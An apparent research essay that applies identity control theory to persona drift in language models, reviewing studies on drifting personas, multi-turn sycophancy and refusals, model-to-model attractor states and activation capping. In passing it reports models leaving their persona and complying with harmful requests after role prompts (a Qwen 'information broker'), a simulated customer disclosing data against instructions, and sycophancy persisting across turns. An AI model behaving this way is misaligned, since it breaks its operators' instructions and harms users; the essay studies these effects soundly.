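A model could also get its reading by describing itself, as people do in a questionnaire. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play someone with strong, moderate or weak signs of ADHD and had them talk about their working day with a neutral partner for 18 turns. At three points, each model answered an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three of the seven models also acted as observers and rated the same traits from the conversation. Both scores run from 0 to 36.

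| Persona and source of score | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs, self-description | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Strong signs, observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs, self-description | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate signs, observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |

The observers' scores for the strong persona fell by a fifth, while its self-description hardly changed. A loop that took its perception from the self-description would detect no growing error and so wouldn't correct the drift. The self-description probably stays steady because the persona's instructions are still in the prompt and the model can answer from them. If so, the loop would be comparing the standard with a restatement of it instead of with the model's behavior.

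Self-description and behaviour can also disagree from the start. In a follow-up study, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told models only that they were students. The models rated themselves 18.2 on average on the same scale, while observers who read the models' accounts of a school day rated them 4.4.

The drift in behaviour may partly reflect a change of subject. In the follow-up's open conversations, the observers' scores for the strong persona fell by 4.0 points over nine turns. The scores fell by only 0.1 when fixed questions kept bringing the conversation back to lessons, group work and homework. A restless student has fewer chances to seem restless once the conversation moves away from school, so the persona may have stayed intact. But the questions could also have restored a fading persona each time.

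Asking a model to describe itself is still useful, because behaviour can also hide a break in character. Fraile Navarro's agents chatted normally after losing their description of Paul, and only a direct question revealed that they no longer spoke as him. For gradual drift, though, a feedback loop would need to monitor behaviour. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave that job to a second model and cut drift by 87 percent.

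### How far to trust a questionnaire

A model's answers about itself also change for reasons that have nothing to do with its persona. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues studied this in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, using a testing framework called PERSIST to collect more than two million responses. They gave open models two standard personality questionnaires in 250 question orders. To remove random variation, they had the models always choose their most likely next token.

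Changing the order changed the answers. Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. If two such answers vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.42 (0.3 × √2), so a change of half a point between the start and end of a conversation could be random variation. Averaging several questions about one trait reduces this variation, but by less if a new order shifts all the answers in the same direction.

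Most of the obvious ways to make answers more consistent failed. Letting models reason before answering usually made their answers vary more, even though the models generally gave each answer with more confidence. When Tosato and colleagues rewrote questions to suit a language model, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied about as much as before. Models playing a Buddhist monk did answer more consistently than the default assistant.

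These results are compatible with the flat self-descriptions in *Stable Personas*, which are averages over several hundred conversations with the same questionnaire. Averaging hides the variation in single readings, but a controller would have to act on one reading at a time. If a loop corrects a quarter of the measured error on each turn, a reading that is wrong by 0.4 points would move a persona that was exactly on target by 0.1 points. A loop that corrects the whole error in one step would move it by 0.4 points. A stronger loop therefore protects a persona better against disturbances but also moves it further off target when a reading is wrong.

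## Whether a persona returns after a disturbance

If a model corrects its own deviations, its drift in a long conversation should level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) report in *Drift No More?* that drift does level off, and they attribute this to a restoring force. Their paper comes closest to fitting the turn-by-turn formula to language models, although it isn't about identity.

### Drift that levels off

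Dongre and colleagues measure drift by comparing a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn, both models read the same conversation and assign a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

D = sum over all tokens of q × ln(q/p)

Here q is the test model's probability for a token and p is the reference model's. If the two models assign the same probabilities, D is zero. If only two tokens were possible, and the test model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the reference model gave them 0.5 each, D would be 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

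The paper then describes how D changes from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is the systematic part of the change and depends on the current divergence D, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of an outside reminder. If g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high, D settles around a level where the average change is zero. The earlier formula is a special case without noise or reminders, in which g(D) = d − kD and D settles at d/k.

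Dongre and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user pressed it to be more conversational and add a personal anecdote. The other task used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer deals with a shop's or airline's AI agent. The test model played the customer, with a goal and a personal profile. One of these customers revealed its date of birth despite instructions not to.

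Divergence in the τ-bench conversations stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. In further runs, Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the goal and profile from 1 to 5.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence | Divergence with reminders | Judge's score | Judge's score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
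| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The reminders lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, though in some cases it rose again afterwards. Leins and colleagues later found that reminders slowed a persona's drift but didn't stop it. Because reminders come from outside the model, their success doesn't show that a model would recover alone. The evidence for a restoring force comes from a regression.

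### The same slope from a die

Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn, given its current level:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, high values tend to fall afterwards, which they interpret as a restoring force. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b. In the turn-by-turn formula, b equals −k, so a loop that removes a quarter of the error each turn has a slope of −0.25. The table gives their results for the rewriting task, where R² is the share of the variation in the changes that the line accounts for.

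| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Estimated equilibrium | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 1.8 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | 14.8 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | 20.4 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 0.54 |

All six slopes are negative, but repeated rolls of a die also give a negative slope, even though each roll is independent of the one before and nothing corrects it. After a 6, the next roll is 2.5 lower on average, and after a 1 it is 2.5 higher. The average change is 3.5 minus the current roll, which gives a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5.

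If a series varies independently around a fixed mean with variance s², the covariance between its current level and its next change is −s². Regressing the change on the level therefore gives a slope of −s²/s² = −1. The changes have a variance of 2s², so R² is (s²)²/(s² × 2s²) = 0.5. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B had slopes of −0.96 and −1.05, each with an R² of 0.49, which is almost exactly what independent noise would produce.

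The GPT-4.1 results are the most informative because the test model and the reference are the same model. It can hardly have drifted from itself, yet the regression gives the slope that Dongre and colleagues treat as a sign of a restoring force.

A slope near −1 counts against the possibility that errors pile up without correction, which would give a slope close to zero over a long series. But eight turns supply only seven changes, and in a series that short even uncorrected errors tend to give a negative slope. Suppose a value moves up or down by 1 on a coin toss, and someone fits the line to just two moves. The slope is 0 if both moves go the same way and −2 if they go opposite ways, so the average is −1. This bias is smaller with seven moves, but it is still present.

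The estimates also fit the paper's theory badly. The theory assumes that a deviation shrinks by some factor between 0 and 1 each turn, which requires a slope between −1 and 0. Only GPT-4.1 without reminders meets this condition. The slope of −2.44 for Llama 3.1 8B would mean that the model overcorrects so much that its swings keep growing. More likely, seven points are too few for a reliable estimate.

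The flat curves are better evidence against runaway drift than the slopes are. Eight turns isn't long, but *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds when another model, Llama 2 70B, talked to itself.

It is also unclear how much of the divergence is drift. Llama and GPT-4.1 word things differently in any conversation, so their replies diverge even without a disturbance. Llama 3.1 70B could have a divergence of 15 while following its instructions perfectly. And if the user's requests made both models equally chatty, the divergence between them wouldn't change, so the measure wouldn't show the drift. Comparing each model's replies with its own replies in an undisturbed conversation would avoid both problems.

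The reminders had mixed effects here, too. The estimated equilibrium fell for Llama 3.1 8B but rose for Llama 3.1 70B, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift. The models were also playing customers or following formatting rules. The best data on the trained Assistant persona come from the conversations that Lu and colleagues recorded.

### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues gave their three models no system prompt, so the persona at the start of each conversation came from training. For each of the four subjects (coding, writing, therapy and the nature of AI), they invented five users with 20 topics each, which made 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 simulated the users in separate runs, in case the results depended on which model was used.

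All three models drifted in therapy-like and philosophical conversations but hardly at all in coding and writing, whichever simulator played the user.

Messages such as technical questions and requests to write a checklist or tighten a draft kept a model close to the Assistant. Messages that moved it away included confessions of distress, requests for a particular literary voice, and demands that the model describe its inner life, such as "what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

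Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 messages per model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a message's meaning. The latest message predicted the next reply's position on the Assistant Axis with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but the R² for the change from the previous reply was only 0.10.

The model may be responding to each message directly, or it may have a weak loop that most messages overpower. The low figure for change doesn't count against a direct response, because the change depends as much on the previous message as on the current one, and the regression left the previous message out. Suppose four messages call for positions of 10, 10, 4 and 4, and the model supplies exactly those. The changes are 0, −6 and 0. The third and fourth messages call for the same position, but the change is −6 at the third and 0 at the fourth.

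If successive messages were unrelated, a direct response would give an R² for change of exactly half the R² for position, or about 0.27 to 0.39. Messages in a real conversation resemble each other, which lowers the R² for change further. With an R² of 0.65 for position, it falls to 0.10 once the pulls of successive messages correlate at about 0.56. A correlation that high seems quite plausible when a user spends fifteen turns on the same troubles, so a direct response could explain the results without a feedback loop.

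A feedback loop would also fit the results. Suppose that, without correction, messages would move a persona with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everything else with a standard deviation of 5. Messages would then account for 100/(100 + 25), or 80 percent, of the variance. A loop with a gain of 4 divides both standard deviations by 5, leaving 2 points and 1 point. Messages still account for 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of the variance, so R² is the same as it was without the loop.

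Measuring the feedback loop's gain requires the same baseline as Powers's test, and nobody has one for a chat model. We can say only that if these models have such a loop, it is too weak to keep them within the Assistant's range when a conversation turns to grief or consciousness.

Lu and colleagues also began 2,750 conversations by giving a model one of 275 roles and an unrelated question, then followed each opening with each of the same 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave harmful answers in the second turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52). Since every opening was followed by the same questions, the latest message could not explain the differences, so something from the first turn mattered. It may have been the role's description, which was still in the conversation and could have shaped both replies.

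Their conversation with Qwen as a crooked information broker suggests that a persona's activations can return to their usual range before its behavior fully recovers. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests. Once its activations were back in the Assistant's range, the user asked for help getting a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the reruns.

### What carries over between turns

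A direct response leaves none of a deviation by the next turn, while a system without correction carries all of it forward. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured where three open models lie between these extremes. They recorded whether each reply in a conversation contained a refusal, a false answer or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, they then added the probability that a model shows it again after just showing it to the probability that a model still doesn't show it after just not showing it.

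If replies ignored the past, these two probabilities would add up to 1. For refusals on one set of questions, they were 0.90 and 0.67, which add up to 1.57. Subtracting 1 gives the average share of a deviation that remains at the next turn, which corresponds to 1 − k in the turn-by-turn formula. The average sum across six sets of questions was 1.31, so a little under a third remained. Unlike the regression in *Drift No More?*, this method compares models with the right baseline, which is replies that ignore the past.

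However, the order of the questions probably caused much of this persistence. Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, and two harmful requests in a row will produce two refusals even if the first reply has no effect on the second. When they shuffled the questions, most of the carry-over disappeared. With Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared answers to the same question after different kinds of previous reply. Their figures for this comparison add up to between 1.03 and 1.20, with an average of 1.10, so only about a tenth of a deviation persisted.

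A sum below 1 would be more interesting for identity control theory because it would mean that a lapse makes another lapse less likely, as when someone snaps at a colleague and is careful for the rest of the day. Of eight sums that Simhi and colleagues report for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only one was below 1, at 0.99.

Some effects of a conversation become visible only when the subject changes. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some thousands of steps long. At various points, they copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, then discarded it. Control copies answered the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. In one case, the copy with the filler said it had no preferences, while the copy with the coding session chose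 Python.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models using one long session and scored how assistant-like their answers were on a scale from 0 to 3. For 17 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In many cases the gap was already there at the earliest measurement and did not grow. It usually remained after compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

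Lu and colleagues' coding conversations may have looked stable partly because they contained only coding replies, which call for the Assistant persona anyway. But it is debatable whether a coding assistant that likes Python is out of character, and a model that has just read thousands of characters of mock Latin may be unusually guarded.

The constant gap could be the steady offset of a feedback loop working against a constant disturbance, or a direct response to a conversation full of code and tool output. Ding and colleagues found that shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, which makes a response to the kind of text more likely than a gradual build-up. The coding text was also still in front of the model when it answered, so the disturbance hadn't really stopped.

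### Pushing a persona and letting go

A better experiment would push a persona away from its usual behaviour for several turns, then stop and send a series of neutral messages. A control conversation would contain the same neutral messages without the push, and the difference between the two would show how much of the deviation remained. The neutral messages should leave the model free to answer in several ways, because requests for explanations, like those that brought the information broker back, draw Assistant-like replies from almost any starting point.

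The experimenter would run this test once with the pushing turns left in the conversation and once with them deleted. Different explanations of stability predict different results.

| If the model... | Pushing turns kept | Pushing turns deleted |
|---|---|---|
| responds only to the latest message | normal at the first neutral turn | normal at once |
| is influenced by old text in proportion to its share of the conversation | slow return, slower after a longer push | normal at once |
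| corrects deviations that it detects | similar share removed each turn after a short or long push | normal at once |
| has stored the change in a file or memory | deviation may last | deviation may last |

Varying the length of the push helps distinguish correction from dilution, the gradual weakening of old text as new text is added. Suppose someone pushes for 5 turns and then sends 4 neutral messages. The pushing turns now make up 5/9 of the conversation, so dilution would leave about 56 percent of the deviation. After a 20-turn push and the same 4 neutral messages, it would leave 20/24, or about 83 percent. A feedback loop that removes 13 percent of the deviation each turn would leave about 57 percent in both cases.

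The closest published experiment, *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026), is about how users open up to chatbots. Simulated users revealed more and more about themselves over seven turns, ending with their worst fears, then returned to practical matters for four turns with all the earlier text still in the conversation. Other simulated users with the same profiles never confided anything deep. Kwok and colleagues compared four models' replies to the two groups on 26 behaviours, such as empathy, agreement and presenting themselves as human.

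At the deepest point, 38 of the 104 combinations of model and behaviour differed between the groups. After four shallow turns, 30 of the 38 still differed, and the median difference was 58 percent of its original size. Estimates for individual models ranged from 38 percent for Phi-4 to 78 percent for Qwen3-32B.

Kwok and colleagues selected the behaviours that differed most at turn 7, so the later decline in those differences could have been regression to the mean. To check, they selected behaviours using half of the user profiles and measured the decline using the other half. The decline appeared in all 100 estimates made this way, so the return is probably real.

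The deviation fell to 58 percent of its peak over four turns, as it would if a feedback loop removed about 13 percent of it each turn. Dilution predicts nearly the same figure, 64 percent, because the first seven turns made up the whole conversation at the peak but only 7 of its 11 turns at the end. Since every push in this part of the study had the same length, the results can't distinguish the two explanations.

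The remaining difference also wasn't always an error. One simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and, four turns later, mentioned having to find the instructions for a school project. The model advised stopping and asking an adult for help if the search set off another attack. That may be overcautious, but most people would expect a friend to remember the panic attacks.

The shallow messages may not have been equally neutral in both groups, since the simulated user could see the last six turns when writing each one. Kwok and colleagues avoided this problem in another part of the study by adding the same test messages to conversations with different histories. The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons. The history most often affected whether the model accepted the user's way of seeing the situation, with significant differences in 18 of 32 comparisons. A model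 that responded only to the latest message would not show these differences, though most comparisons showed no significant difference.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) deleted the earlier text, but it tested facts rather than character. A simulated user insisted increasingly strongly on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then retracted the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman measured how much more probability seven open models gave to the wrong answer than they did in a fresh conversation, using two sets of questions.

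Only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and question set returned to normal when the user admitted being wrong, but all 14 did when Shnaidman deleted the conversation about the wrong answer. For five combinations with large effects, Shnaidman also deleted the pressure bit by bit.

| Text left in the conversation | Extra probability for the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| All of the user's pressure | 0.462 |
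| All but the strongest turn | 0.408 |
| Only the mildest pressure | 0.278 |
| None of the pressure | 0.001 |

A neutral conversation had no comparable effect, so the length of the text wasn't responsible. The pressure affected the models only while it remained in the transcript, as one would expect of models that keep no other record between replies. But Shnaidman tested each model straight after the reset, without any neutral turns in which it might have recovered gradually.

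As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study in which researchers disturb a trained persona, stop, and then track its return on neutral turns, both with and without the earlier text. Even that experiment would not show what the model was reacting to. Shnaidman's transcripts contained both the user's insistence and the model's own agreement, and Shnaidman notes that the results can't separate their effects. The difference is crucial in Burke's theory because the feedback loop responds to how one is coming across.

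An experimenter could keep the user's messages but replace the model's out-of-character replies with in-character ones. If the persona was later more Assistant-like when its lapses were left in the conversation than when they were replaced, that would be hard to explain except as correction. If leaving them in led to more lapses, the model would mostly be imitating itself. A weak feedback loop could still be limiting how far the persona drifted, and the experimenter would have to vary how long the user pushed it out of character to find out.

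## How the conversation partner affects the persona

In Burke's theory, a person learns how they are coming across largely from other people. If one pupil calls a teacher unfair, she can weigh the remark against the reactions of other pupils, their parents and her colleagues. A chat model usually has only one user's reactions to go by. That user is also the main source of disturbance, so a single message can both push the persona away from its identity standard and be the only outside evidence of how the persona is coming across.

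A user's feedback about a persona's manner can easily be wrong. Suppose a persona's standard for warmth is 7 out of 10 and its replies match it, but a demanding user complains that they feel like a 4. A strong feedback loop that relied on the user would raise the warmth to 10, the level this user would rate as 7. A model that only continued the conversation plausibly might turn colder, since the complaint describes a cold assistant. An experimenter could therefore give a model false feedback about its manner and see which way it moves, as Swann and Hill did with people.

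People seem to rely on feedback less than Burke's theory implies. Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, reviewed eight studies with 569 participants and argue that people work out how others see them mainly from how they see themselves. One reason, according to research by Felson that Stets and Burke describe, is that people tend to keep unfavourable opinions to themselves. Felson also found that people judge a group's view of them more accurately than a particular person's. Relying on a self-view in this way protects it from one unfair critic, but it weakens the feedback loop. If people's perception of how others see them comes mostly from the identity standard, the comparator will find little error even when others see them differently. Models that keep describing themselves as their assigned persona while their behaviour drifts would have the same problem.

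### Who yields when two people disagree

Swann's early experiments with Mark Snyder showed people becoming what others expected. Participants whose partners thought they were hostile became aggressive, and those whose partners thought they were extraverted became sociable, because the partners treated them accordingly. But Swann noticed that some participants resisted these expectations, and he set out to learn when they would succeed.

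In *A Battle of Wills* (1984), Swann and Ely gave interviewers a false idea of how extraverted each interviewee was. The interviewers then asked questions that invited matching answers. Interviewees who were unsure of their self-view tended to go along with an interviewer who was very sure. Those who were certain resisted, and the interviewers eventually changed their minds. If certainty acts like loop gain, the outcome depends on both parties' gains.

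In *Identity Negotiation in Roommate Relationships*, McNulty and Swann (1994) looked for the same contest outside the laboratory, first in 69 pairs of new college roommates and then in 95. Students' self-views predicted how their roommates' opinions of them would change, and the roommates' opinions predicted changes in the self-views. Few pairs showed both effects, so mutual adjustment seems to have been uncommon.

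The partner's status also matters. In a 1999 study of newly married couples by Cast, Stets and Burke, the spouse with more education, a better occupation and a higher income had more influence on the other's self-view and on how the other saw them. Status wasn't assigned at random, though, so other differences may explain this influence. For example, a well-paid spouse may also be surer of who they are.

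According to Swann, people also maintain their self-views by choosing friends who see them as they see themselves, signalling who they are through clothes and possessions, and behaving in ways that draw out the reactions they expect. In one experiment, participants who thought they were dislikable got the least favourable reactions when they suspected that their partner liked them. A chat model can't choose its users and has no clothes or possessions, so it has to rely mostly on what it writes.

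The user's role may also affect the persona. Stets and Burke hold that every identity has a counter-identity, as a teacher has students. The Assistant's counter-identity is presumably a user with a task. A user who arrives as a grieving friend calls for a different counterpart, which may be one reason emotional conversations move models away from the Assistant. In that case the user has activated another identity, and the Assistant's feedback loop, if it has one, may not be running.

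### Two controllers and one persona

Now suppose that the user has a definite idea of the character they want and keeps correcting the model towards it, while the model corrects itself towards its usual persona. Both act on the same variable, p:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k₁ × (r₁ − p(t)) + k₂ × (r₂ − p(t))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two standards, and k₁ and k₂ are the gains, the share of its own error that each party removes per turn. Suppose the model has a standard of 10 and a gain of 0.1, and the user has a standard of 2 and a gain of 0.3.

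| Turn | Persona | Model's correction | User's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 7.6 | +0.24 | −1.68 |
| 2 | 6.16 | +0.38 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 5.30 | +0.47 | −0.99 |
| Settled | 4 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

As with two standards inside one model, the persona settles at the average weighted by gain:

(0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 2)/(0.1 + 0.3) = 4

The model's error stays at 6 and the user's at 2, so both keep correcting for as long as the conversation lasts. If both double their gains, the persona still settles at 4, but each has to push by 1.2 points a turn to keep it there. Strong controllers can also destabilise each other. A gain of 1.2 per turn is stable for one party alone, but two such parties have a combined gain of 2.4, which makes the persona swing back and forth more and more widely.

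Unlike the steady push in the earlier formula, a user like this pushes harder when the model resists. Raising the model's gain from 0.1 to 1 moves the settled persona from 4 to about 8.2 and triples the user's push, from 0.6 to about 1.8 points a turn. An experiment with a fixed script of hostile messages would miss this escalation.

The conflict ends if someone's standard changes. If both standards drift towards the perception at the same rate, as Burke's theory allows, they meet at 4. If only the user's standard drifts, it eventually reaches 10, and so does the persona, even though the model has the lower gain. At a drift of 1 percent of the gap per turn, half the remaining distance closes about every 280 turns. In the long run, the outcome matches the standard of the party that never adapts. The interviewers in *A Battle of Wills* gave way like this when they faced someone who was certain.

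An ordinary chat doesn't change a model's weights, but it can change what a user wants. The equations therefore imply that someone who talks to the same companion for months might end up content with its default character, if the model corrects itself at all. If the model's gain is zero, the persona moves to 2 instead, and the user has nothing left to correct.

### When partners amplify each other

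Two partners can also push in the same direction. Suppose each message matches the enthusiasm of the last and adds 10 percent. An enthusiasm of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten messages, 6.7 after twenty and 17.4 after thirty. This is positive feedback, in which a deviation causes a larger deviation, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound gets louder and louder.

A small correction would prevent this. If each speaker also removed a tenth of the deviation before replying, each message would be 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times as enthusiastic as the last, and the enthusiasm would slowly fade. So when a trait does keep escalating, the speakers must be correcting it less than they amplify it, or it may not be part of their standard.

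Real conversations can't grow more enthusiastic forever. If the scale stops at 10, every conversation that starts above zero ends at 10. If someone then lowers the enthusiasm to 6, it returns to 10 within six messages. An observer would see a stable endpoint, although neither speaker is aiming for it.

### Debates between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping studied how models affect each other over 20-turn debates. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points. Each debate covered one of 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms or the death penalty, with one speaker instructed to argue for and the other against. The speakers were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). Ko and Geiping converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its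 topic, so that differences between topics wouldn't hide differences between models.

Self-play debates began in a similar region and then separated by model, including when the roles were neutral. Repeated debates ended in similar places. To measure how distinct the endpoints were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of the model's own final replies. They interpret any score above 1 as a sign of separation, and the scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

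However, this score can't fall below 1. For any two groups of points A and B,

average squared distance = spread of A + spread of B + (distance between centres)²

and dividing by the spread of A gives 1 plus something that is never negative. Two copies of one model would score about 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The models do still differ. From the published figures, the squared distance between the centres of Nemotron and its nearest rival works out at 0.115, about five times what chance would produce with 20 topics.

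The replies also end up spread over a broad region. For five of the eight models, replies on different topics were further apart at the end of the debate than at the beginning. If the replies were moving into a narrow attractor, they should have moved closer together.

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured each model's pull towards its partner. A pull of 0 means the model ended where it had with its own copy, and a pull of 1 means it ended where the partner had with the partner's own copy. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and moved its partners more than they moved it. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67, but it was paired only with GPT-4o mini.

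Some of this pull could appear even if the models didn't influence each other. If a model's debate with its copy happens to end somewhere unusual, its next debate will probably end somewhere more typical, and part of that change would be measured as movement towards the partner. For two models that usually end in the same region and vary equally from run to run, the measured pull would be about 0.5 even with no influence.

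Traits give firmer evidence of influence because Ko and Geiping compared averages over whole debates, so one odd ending matters much less. In debates with copies of themselves, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 out of 1 for commenting on the conversation itself, and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. Other models made such comments more often when debating Haiku than when debating their own copies.

In mixed play, the distance between partners' final replies was on average only 24 percent smaller than the distance between their self-play endpoints. Each model seems to have picked up some of its partner's manner and kept much of its own. This doesn't look like two controllers acting on one variable, which would end in the same place. Models also didn't amplify everything. When two copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinion settled at a steady level instead of growing more extreme.

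### Claude's spiritual conversations

The best-known example of a runaway conversation is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic connected two copies of the model, gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom", and recorded 200 conversations of 30 turns. In at least 90 percent of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations turned to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit words, emoji and blank messages that stood for silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

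Anthropic had not trained Claude to do this. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander compares it to having an image generator copy its own picture repeatedly, until small biases turn the picture into a caricature. Similarly, each copy of Claude may have responded with slightly more warmth than its partner had shown.

When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before any spiritual talk. This fits amplification, which needs time to build up, but fits poorly with the idea that the spiritual state was a standard, because the copies would then have left without correcting the error.

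Conversations with later Claude models end differently. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers 200 such conversations per model and sorts them by how they ended.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | spiritual affirmations and symbols | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | exchange of single emoji | 57% |
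| Claude Mythos Preview | coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The most common topics changed too. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview's conversations were mostly about its uncertainty over its own experience. Claude Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself, as it did in the debates. Because this habit appears in two quite different settings, it is a better candidate for a stable trait than most of the ways the conversations ended.

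According to Anthropic, the spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. But *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of that generation, reached the spiritual phases in the first half of its conversations and stayed there. The two sources may have counted different things. In *Worldviews*, a judging model had to place each conversation in one of six phases, and the last, "symbolic compression", could easily include an exchange of emoji that Anthropic would count separately.

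### What an endpoint can't prove

*Worldviews* found the same ending in models from three other developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. If the finding holds, the spiritual state is unlikely to be part of what distinguishes Claude from other models. Warm, agreeable assistants may tend to end up in this state when nobody gives them a task.

Conversations between other models end differently. The 2026 forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that kept refining a planning document and asking each other for details that only a user could have supplied. In Burke's terms, both copies kept the Assistant persona but lacked its counter-identity, a user to assist.

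In the comments on the post, one reader asks whether the endings show what models prefer. Another replies that someone can finish a bowl of crisps one handful at a time without wanting to have eaten them all. The post's author suspects that the endings appear when a long, strange conversation wears away the effects of post-training and the model falls back on its base model's habits. If so, the endings would show where a persona fails rather than a standard it maintains. An exchange of single emoji hardly seems like the character that Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 to have.

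A microphone and loudspeaker also howl at much the same pitch every time, because of the equipment and the room, though nobody set that pitch as a target. To test whether a model has the spiritual state as its standard, an experimenter could replace one of the two copies with a partner that sends friendly but even-tempered messages whatever it receives. Mutual amplification would then stop, but a model with that standard would still move toward the spiritual state. Anthropic's automated safety tests came fairly close to this, since the partner had its own agenda and the model often had a task. Opus 4 still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of them, including one conversation that began with plans for a criminal network. But the partner was also responding to what Claude wrote, so it could have amplified Claude's replies even if the tests weren't designed for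 that.

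## Correcting a persona from outside the model

Engineers who want a steadier persona can build a feedback loop around a model, regardless of how the model works internally. They choose the standard, the measurement and the correction, so they can change one part at a time and see the effect.

*Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory* (Asghar, Kobyzev et al., 2020) describes an early loop of this kind. The standard was a pair of identities, either two friends or two enemies, with their usual ratings for goodness, power and liveliness. To rate an incoming sentence on the same scales, the system predicted which of 64 emoji would suit it and averaged the ratings that two people had given those emoji. It then used Heise's equations to calculate the ratings of a reply that would minimize deflection, and a neural network trained on film dialogue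 wrote a sentence to match those ratings.

The choice of identities changed both the error and the correction. Between friends, the sentence "i hate you" had a deflection of 17.09, and the corrective reply under the theory was one like "care for" or "caress". Between enemies, the deflection was only 2.21, and the corrective reply was one like "bellow at".

The output was the weakest part of the loop. Judges approved about 74 percent of the system's readings of sentences, but at most 27.6 percent of its replies fitted both the user's sentence and the target ratings. The better version of the complete system scored 0.59 out of 2 for emotional suitability when playing enemies, compared with 0.41 for a network without the theory. Neither version did significantly better than that network when playing friends. Today's models write a sentence in a given mood much more easily, and engineers can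 also correct their activations directly.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues use the Assistant Axis as the measurement in a method they call activation capping. At each token, the method measures how far the activations extend along the axis. If the reading is below a threshold, the method adds just enough of the axis to bring the reading up to the threshold:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

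Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading, and τ is the threshold. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces h.

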